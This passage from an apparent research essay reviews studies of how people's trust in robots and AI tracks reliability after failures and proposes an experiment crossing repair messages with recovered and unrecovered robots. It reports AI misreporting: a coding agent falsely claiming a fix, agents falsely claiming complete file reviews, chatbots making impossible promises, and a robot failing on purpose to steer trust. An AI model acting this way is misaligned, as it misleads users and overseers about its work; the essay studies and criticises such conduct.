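A later experiment, *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), tested confidence levels against a promise. In it, 61 students at a US military college completed eight missions and were told that each mission used a new robot. Every robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings, so the robots differed only in their looks and messages. Half of the robots admitted each mistake and said they would update their algorithms after the mission.

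| Robot's message | Trust in its ability (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2.86 |
| Verdict and promise | 3.13 |
| Verdict and confidence | 5.09 |
| Verdict, confidence and promise | 5.05 |

The confidence levels raised trust by about two points. The promise raised trust by 0.27 points when the robot gave no confidence level and not at all when it gave one. Overall, the promise had no significant effect on trust or decisions. Wang and colleagues point out that participants never saw whether a robot kept its promise, because they moved on to a different robot after each mission.

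Without confidence levels, people followed 89% of the reports but made only 69% of their decisions correctly. Wang and colleagues call this overtrust, because 89% is more than the robot's 80% reliability. But someone who followed every report would have been right 80% of the time. The same equations show that people must have followed almost all the wrong reports and rejected only right ones. Perhaps a mistake made them cautious at the next building, where the robot was usually right. Telling them to rely on the robot less would not have helped. With confidence levels, people followed 79% of the reports and made 85% of their decisions correctly.

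The confidence levels didn't help people understand what was wrong with the robot. When the robot gave only its verdict, 41% of people correctly identified which part needed repair, compared with 28% when it also gave its confidence level. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who had the confidence levels stopped trying to work out the cause. This could matter after a repair, since someone who doesn't know the camera is broken can't judge whether a new microphone will solve the problem.

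In Desai and colleagues' slalom experiments, feedback also improved behaviour without changing trust. According to Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, the 16 people who drove the robot with added feedback trusted it no more or less than those who drove without feedback, but they made better choices about when to let it drive. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often, so Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

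### General warnings about a system's limits

A general warning about a system's weaknesses seems to do much less. Before the melanoma experiment began, Ventura and colleagues gave five groups different introductions to the AI. One group saw no example predictions, one saw two confident predictions, one saw two unconfident ones, and one saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's answer.

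It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Compared with showing no examples, the warning had some effect on how people rated individual predictions. It had no effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trusted AI. The warning's effect on the calibration of individual ratings was inconsistent and depended on which performance measure Ventura and colleagues used.

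The content of the warning may explain this. People learned from it that the AI could be fragile, but not which of the next 15 predictions to doubt. Participants in the reconnaissance studies did get that information from the confidence levels, and they saw the results when they entered the buildings. Participants in the melanoma study couldn't learn when to apply the warning because they didn't see the correct diagnoses.

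### Trust that survives bad advice

A machine's appearance and manner can also affect how closely trust follows reliability. *Almost Human* (de Visser and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, a humanlike avatar or a person. People kept more of their trust when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the advisers used humanlike repair messages.

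Resilience can be a strength if people tend to overreact to isolated mistakes, but it is a weakness when the adviser has become less reliable. Suppose people trust a computer and an avatar equally at first, and both are right 90% of the time. The table uses invented figures to compare one unlucky mistake with a lasting fall in reliability to 50%.

| What happened | Actual reliability | Trust in computer | Error | Trust in avatar | Error |
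|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unlucky mistake | 90% | 70% | −20 points | 85% | −5 points |
| Lasting decline | 50% | 55% | +5 points | 75% | +25 points |

In these experiments, all the advisers became less reliable at the same rate, so a smaller fall in trust meant that people responded less to a real change, which is a loss of resolution. Whether people also overtrusted the advisers depends on where their trust started and how it compares with reliability when both are measured in the same units. Either way, any trust that people keep because of an avatar's face is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

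The effect of appearance may wear off as people gain experience. Half of the robots in Wang and colleagues' 2018 experiment looked like dogs and half like ordinary machines on wheels. After the first mission, participants trusted the machine-like robots more than the dog-like ones (4.39 compared with 3.58), but from the second mission onwards the difference was no longer significant. By then, trust depended on whether the robot gave its confidence. Each mission had 15 buildings, so researchers who test only three pieces of advice could easily mistake a first impression for a lasting effect.

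### Who gets credit for a correction

A system can regain trust by performing well only if people give it credit for what it does. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people give an AI credit for correcting a human expert. In their simulation, 157 people played students choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice, then found the mistake by checking a rule book, by consulting an AI, or through an automatic alert from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

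The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. But people trusted the AI no more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been none to catch. A Bayesian analysis also favoured the conclusion that it made no difference whether the adviser consulted the AI or the AI stepped in automatically.

The AI was always right, so the study can't show whether trust in it would have followed a change in its reliability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may also have left little room for trust in the AI to vary. Seeing the AI catch one mistake is only weak evidence that it is reliable, and the study could have missed a small rise in trust. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about expecting a system to regain trust by visibly fixing other people's mistakes, because the people it helps may mainly notice that someone made a mistake.

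### Machines that respond to misplaced trust

A system could intervene only when someone seems to be relying on it too much or too little, instead of giving everyone the same message. Okamura and Yamada tested this in their 2020 paper *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. In an online simulation, 116 people used a drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could let the drone inspect a section automatically or inspect it themselves, and the drone's reliability varied with the weather. Software monitored these choices and showed a short cue when a person's choices suggested that their trust didn't match the drone's reliability. The cues significantly improved calibration when people had been trusting the drone too much.

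This method improves on an ordinary repair message because it aims to correct both too much trust and too little. It also uses people's choices, which avoids CRiDiT's problem of mismatched scales. But if fog made the drone less reliable and the software didn't detect the change, the software might encourage someone to rely on the drone when they were right to stop.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot helped people clear a table while estimating how much they trusted it and planning its actions accordingly. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust and, more troublingly, sometimes failed on purpose to lower it. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, this planning improved the team's performance over time.

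A deliberate failure dampens trust with false evidence. Suppose a robot moves plastic bottles perfectly but often breaks wine glasses. If it drops a bottle on purpose, the person may stop it from touching the glasses, which is good. But they may also start moving the bottles themselves, which is unnecessary, and they still don't know that the robot has trouble with glass. A robot that can predict its own failures well enough to plan around them could instead tell the person that it often breaks glasses. The person could then move the glasses and leave the bottles to the robot.

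## An experiment in which the repaired system may still be unreliable

Some of the experiments described so far varied what a system told people after a failure, and others varied how reliable the system was. Researchers need to vary both in the same experiment to learn whether a message helps people recognise a system that has recovered or makes them trust one that hasn't. The design proposed below combines existing methods, and its results are invented examples.

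### The four groups

As in the earlier pipe example, a robot helps people judge from photos whether pipes are cracked. For each photo, participants give their own answer, see the robot's verdict, give a final answer and then learn the truth. The robot works well at first, then makes frequent errors for a while. Then half of the participants read a repair message, and the other half read a neutral notice that the next photos are loading. Within each half, participants are randomly assigned a robot that is right either 60% or 90% of the time from then on.

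| Stage | Photos | Robot's reliability | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 20 | 90% | Decisions, then an estimate |
| Failure | 10 | 50% | Decisions, then an estimate |
| Message or notice | 0 | – | An estimate |
| Afterwards | 30 | 60% or 90% | Decisions, with estimates after 10 and 30 photos |

The estimate is the participant's answer to "Out of the next 100 verdicts, how many will be correct?" Just after the message, participants with the 60% robot and those with the 90% robot have had the same experience, so a change in their estimates at that point comes from the message alone. The later estimates show whether experience corrects that change.

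The neutral notice should last as long as the repair message. In the picture-labelling experiment by Pareek and colleagues, all four messages began by acknowledging that trust had fallen and ended with the AI expressing hope that people could trust it again. The no-repair group read neither part, so comparing a message with silence tested the shared opening and ending as well as the apology or promise between them. Everyone should also see the same kind of failure, because *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that errors of logic often damage trust more than other errors.

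### What one reliability level would hide

Suppose these are the average estimates after the last 30 photos:

| | 60% robot | 90% robot | Average estimate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55% | 80% | 67.5% | 0.83 |
| Repair message | 88% | 90% | 89% | 0.07 |
| Absolute error, no repair | 5 points | 10 points | | |
| Absolute error, repair message | 28 points | 0 points | | |

The message raises average trust by 21.5 points. People with the reliable robot end up trusting it exactly the right amount, but people with the unreliable one go from slightly undertrusting it to overtrusting it by 28 points. The slope falls because the message shrinks the gap between people's estimates for the two robots from 25 points to 2, when the actual gap is 30.

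A study that included only the 90% robot would report a clear success, and calibration scores would support it, because trust rises from 80% to 90% and the error disappears. The picture-labelling experiment has this limitation, since its AI always improved after the message.

Judged by recovered trust, the message would look even more effective in a conventional study of only the 60% robot, the one with which it does the most harm. If everyone's estimate had been 90% before the failure and 50% after it, the recovery share with this robot would be 13% without the message and 95% with it. For the reliable robot, the message raises the share only from 75% to 100%.

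Whether the message is useful overall depends on how many robots that give it have really recovered. If that share is *p* and everyone's estimate equals their group's average, the average errors are

without the message = 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

with the message = 28(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.70. If fewer than 70% of the robots have recovered, users would be better calibrated without the message.

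### True and false messages

Unlike a bare apology, the message "The fault is fixed" makes a claim about the robot's future performance. In the simplest version of the experiment, that claim is true of the 90% robot and false of the 60% one. But a message can also be true of a robot that remains unreliable. Suppose the robot's earlier errors came from misreading blurred photos, and it announces that it now reads them correctly.

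| The message is | 90% robot | 60% robot |
|---|---|---|
| True | Reads blurred photos correctly and makes few other mistakes | Reads blurred photos correctly but often misreads rusty pipes |
| False | Still misreads blurred photos, but few of the photos are blurred | Still misreads blurred photos, and many of the photos are blurred |

These versions would separate people's reaction to the robot's mistakes from their reaction to its false claim, because people can see the same 12 mistakes in 30 photos after either a true or a false message. As with broken promises, a much lower estimate after the false message would suggest that people were punishing the robot for misleading them. Each version needs its own no-repair group that sees the same photos. This is better as a second experiment than as a first because it needs eight groups in all.

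False reports of this kind already occur outside laboratories. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software by itself, to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the fault only after the developer challenged it. Its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

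Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a random sample of 435 work reports. Many of these claims would not have been about repairs, so the figure isn't the share of "it's fixed" messages that are false.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, provide a closer estimate for one kind of claim. They asked agents built on twelve AI models to review collections of files, then checked which files the agents had opened. In 409 of 1,140 runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. It opened every file in only 366 runs. Even if it claimed a complete review in all 366, no more than 47% of such claims were true. A repair message is a different kind of claim, but if "the fault is fixed" were true that rarely, the message in the example would do more harm than good.

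A designer can sometimes tell that a message is false before anyone reads it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that promise things they can't do, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when they run only in reply to a user. A program can detect such a promise from the reply and a list of the chatbot's tools. Four small AI models with no tools made an impossible promise, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 46% of replies to requests for later action. A much stronger model did so in 4%. Telling the small models what they couldn't do reduced their rate to 25%. By the same reasoning, a robot's promise to do better is empty if nothing about the robot can change during the session.

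A group whose message depends on the robot's condition would therefore be a useful addition. The 90% robot would report that the fault is fixed, and the 60% robot would report that it isn't. If people believed these reports, their estimates for the two robots would differ before they saw any new verdicts, which can't happen when both robots give the same message.

### A rule for success

Researchers should count a repair strategy as successful if, compared with no repair, it reduces the error in people's estimates or improves their decisions at both reliability levels. They also need to check that better estimates don't come with worse decisions, or the reverse. For example, after an apology, someone might estimate the robot's reliability more accurately but follow more of its wrong advice out of politeness.

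The rule isn't biased against apologies. Without repair, people in the example underestimated both robots, by 5 and 10 points. An apology that raised every estimate by 5 points would eliminate the first error and halve the second, so it would pass if it didn't make decisions worse. An apology that raised every estimate by 15 points would fail, because it would make people overestimate the 60% robot by 10 points.

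Decisions are a harder test if researchers choose photos that people judge correctly about 75% of the time on their own. The 90% robot is then more accurate than the person, and the 60% robot is less accurate. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's, the person disagrees with the 60% robot on 45 photos in 100, and the robot is right on only 15 of those. The person disagrees with the 90% robot on 30, and that robot is right on 22 or 23 of them. The table shows the final accuracy of people who can't tell good advice from bad.

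| Share of disagreements in which people follow the robot | Accuracy with 60% robot | Accuracy with 90% robot |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 81% |
| 80% | 63% | 87% |

A message that only doubles compliance raises accuracy by six points with one robot and lowers it by six with the other. To improve accuracy with both, a message has to help people recognise which robot they have or which verdicts to doubt. Such tests could realistically find that an intervention does harm. Raees and Papangelis classify the intervention's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the experiments they reviewed, negative in five and not explicit in six.

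A missed crack may cost far more than an unnecessary replacement, so researchers should also score each decision by its cost. They should set the prices before the experiment and explain them to participants.

People who read no message were already within 5 points of the truth about the 60% robot, so even a very good message could reduce their error only slightly. When so little error is left to reduce, researchers could use a weaker rule that requires an improvement at one level and no meaningful harm at the other. They would have to decide in advance how much harm is meaningful, say 3 points of error, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger, since a non-significant result alone wouldn't rule it out.

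Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's advice may make the repair message look less harmful than it would be in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice came closer to relying on it the right amount than those who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A repair message might have a stronger effect on people who see the advice immediately.

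### How much people need to see

Three photos after the message would be far too few to tell the two robots apart. A robot that is right 60% of the time gets three in a row right 22% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake in three 27% of the time. The next table shows how often an observer would confuse the two robots even if they knew that 60% and 90% were the only possibilities and used the best cut-off.

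| Verdicts seen | Judge the robot reliable if it gets at least | 60% robot passes | 90% robot fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 right | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 8 right | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 right | 5% | 4% |
| 30 | 24 right | 2% | 3% |

Thirty photos are enough for a fair test. The 60% robot should make exactly 12 mistakes and the 90% robot exactly 3, so that neither has a lucky or unlucky run and each estimate can be compared with an exact accuracy.

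The mistakes should come in a random order. Pareek and colleagues placed the AI's mistake on the seventh picture in both good phases because early mistakes reduce trust more than later ones. This keeps conditions equal but tests only one sequence, and a message may have a very different effect if the robot fails on the next photo. Researchers can vary the order and still keep the groups comparable by using each random order twice, once for a participant who reads the message and once for a participant who doesn't.

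All this assumes that participants learn whether each verdict was right. If nobody tells them, and they can't judge the photos well themselves, the two robots look much alike and a low slope is weak evidence about the message. Real users often don't find out, so a second version of the experiment could reveal the truth for only ten of the 30 photos. The table shows that even a perfect observer would then mistake the 60% robot for the reliable one 17% of the time. A false message could do lasting damage under these conditions. The 88% estimate in the example is also more plausible here, since few people would give it after seeing 12 mistakes in 30 photos.

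In another version, participants could pay a few cents to have an engineer open a pipe. This would show whether a message makes people stop checking. The developer with the missing tables had to restart the server to discover that the repair had failed, and a more trusting developer might have gone on to other work instead.

### How many people to recruit

The message's effect on trust is 33 points with the 60% robot and 10 with the 90% robot. The 23-point difference is an interaction, which is harder to measure than an average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced experiment, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect estimate. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

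The interaction in the example is slightly larger than the main effect, so the penalty is smaller. The table assumes that estimates within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

| Difference between the message's two effects | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 23 points, as in the example | 24 | 96 |
| 10 points | 126 | 504 |
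| 5 points | 503 | 2,012 |

Researchers shouldn't plan for the first row unless they have good reason to expect such a large difference. Kim, Cha and Jo calculate that they need at least 128 people for their planned experiment on humorous apologies, assuming a conventional medium effect size. For an interaction between two pairs of groups, this effect size means that the benefit of humour would have to differ by a full standard deviation between small and serious errors. If it differed by half as much, they would need about 500 people.

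The success rule needs its own sample size calculation because two separate comparisons must both succeed. If each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that both do is only 64%. Suppose a message reduces error by 10 points at each level, and errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would then need about 83 people per group, or 332 in total, for an 80% chance of showing both improvements.

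Changing the design can reduce these numbers. In *How many participants do I need to test an interaction*, Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022) used simulations to compare ways of gaining power without recruiting more people. Switching to a mixed design, in which each participant experiences some of the conditions, raised power by 75%, and committing in advance to a one-tailed test raised it by 21%. In the pipe experiment, each person could work with both robots but receive only one kind of message. If people's two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 10-point interaction would take 126 people instead of 504, although each would judge twice as many photos.

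Having each participant work with both robots creates an order effect. Someone who has caught the first robot in a false report will be suspicious when the second robot reports a real repair. Half of the participants should therefore start with each robot, but this balances the suspicion without removing it. Researchers should also analyse the data from each participant's first robot separately. If those results differ from the rest, it is safer to rely on them, even though they are based on less data.

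### Giving people false messages

The researchers tell half of the repair group that a fault is fixed when it isn't. The risk is low because the pipes are invented and the payments are small, but participants shouldn't lose money because they believed the researchers. They can earn bonuses for good decisions during the task and receive a top-up at the end to cover whatever the unreliable robot cost them. A false message about a medical device that people depend on would be unacceptable.

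Researchers should also tell participants afterwards which messages were false. Pareek and colleagues describe telling people in the shape task that some shapes were invented, but they don't mention telling anyone that the model update was fictional. Someone who leaves such a study believing that an update improved the AI has a false reason to trust similar announcements.

Researchers can avoid most of the deception by explaining the odds at the start. They could tell everyone that half of the robots recover after a bad spell, and that a robot's message doesn't depend on whether it has recovered. The correct estimate just after the message would then be the average of 60% and 90%, or 75%, with or without a repair message. Any difference between the two groups would be unwarranted trust. Participants who know the odds would probably be warier than ordinary users, so this version may underestimate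 the effect of a false message.

### Is the test artificial or too expensive?

A robot that performs badly for a scheduled period and then reports a repair that never happened is artificial, but so is one that always improves after its apology, as an experiment with only the reliable robot assumes. The coding agent's failed database repair is closer to the unreliable half of the proposed design. Because the task is invented, the results can show whether a message slows people's learning about a robot, but not how many weeks an office would take to recover from a false report.

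Cost is a weaker objection, at least for online experiments. Pareek and colleagues paid each participant US$4 for a 30-picture session that took a median of 14 minutes. At the same rate, 332 people judging 60 pictures each would cost about $2,700 before the recruitment platform's fees. Kim and colleagues already plan four groups of 40 in Esterwood and Robert's open-source warehouse simulator. They could get the basic design with the same number of people by replacing their two levels of error severity with two levels of later reliability, and one of their apologies with silence, although 40 per group could detect only a large interaction. Experiments with physical robots cost much more, so it makes sense to test a message online first.

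Companies could run a more realistic version without knowingly deceiving anyone. When engineers release a repair they believe works, the company could announce it to a random half of users. Later tests would show which repairs had succeeded. Because researchers can't randomly assign real repairs to fail, the failed ones would probably involve harder faults, making them difficult to compare with the successful ones. But because the company chose at random which users saw each announcement, researchers could still measure how it affected users' trust and decisions, separately for successful and failed repairs.
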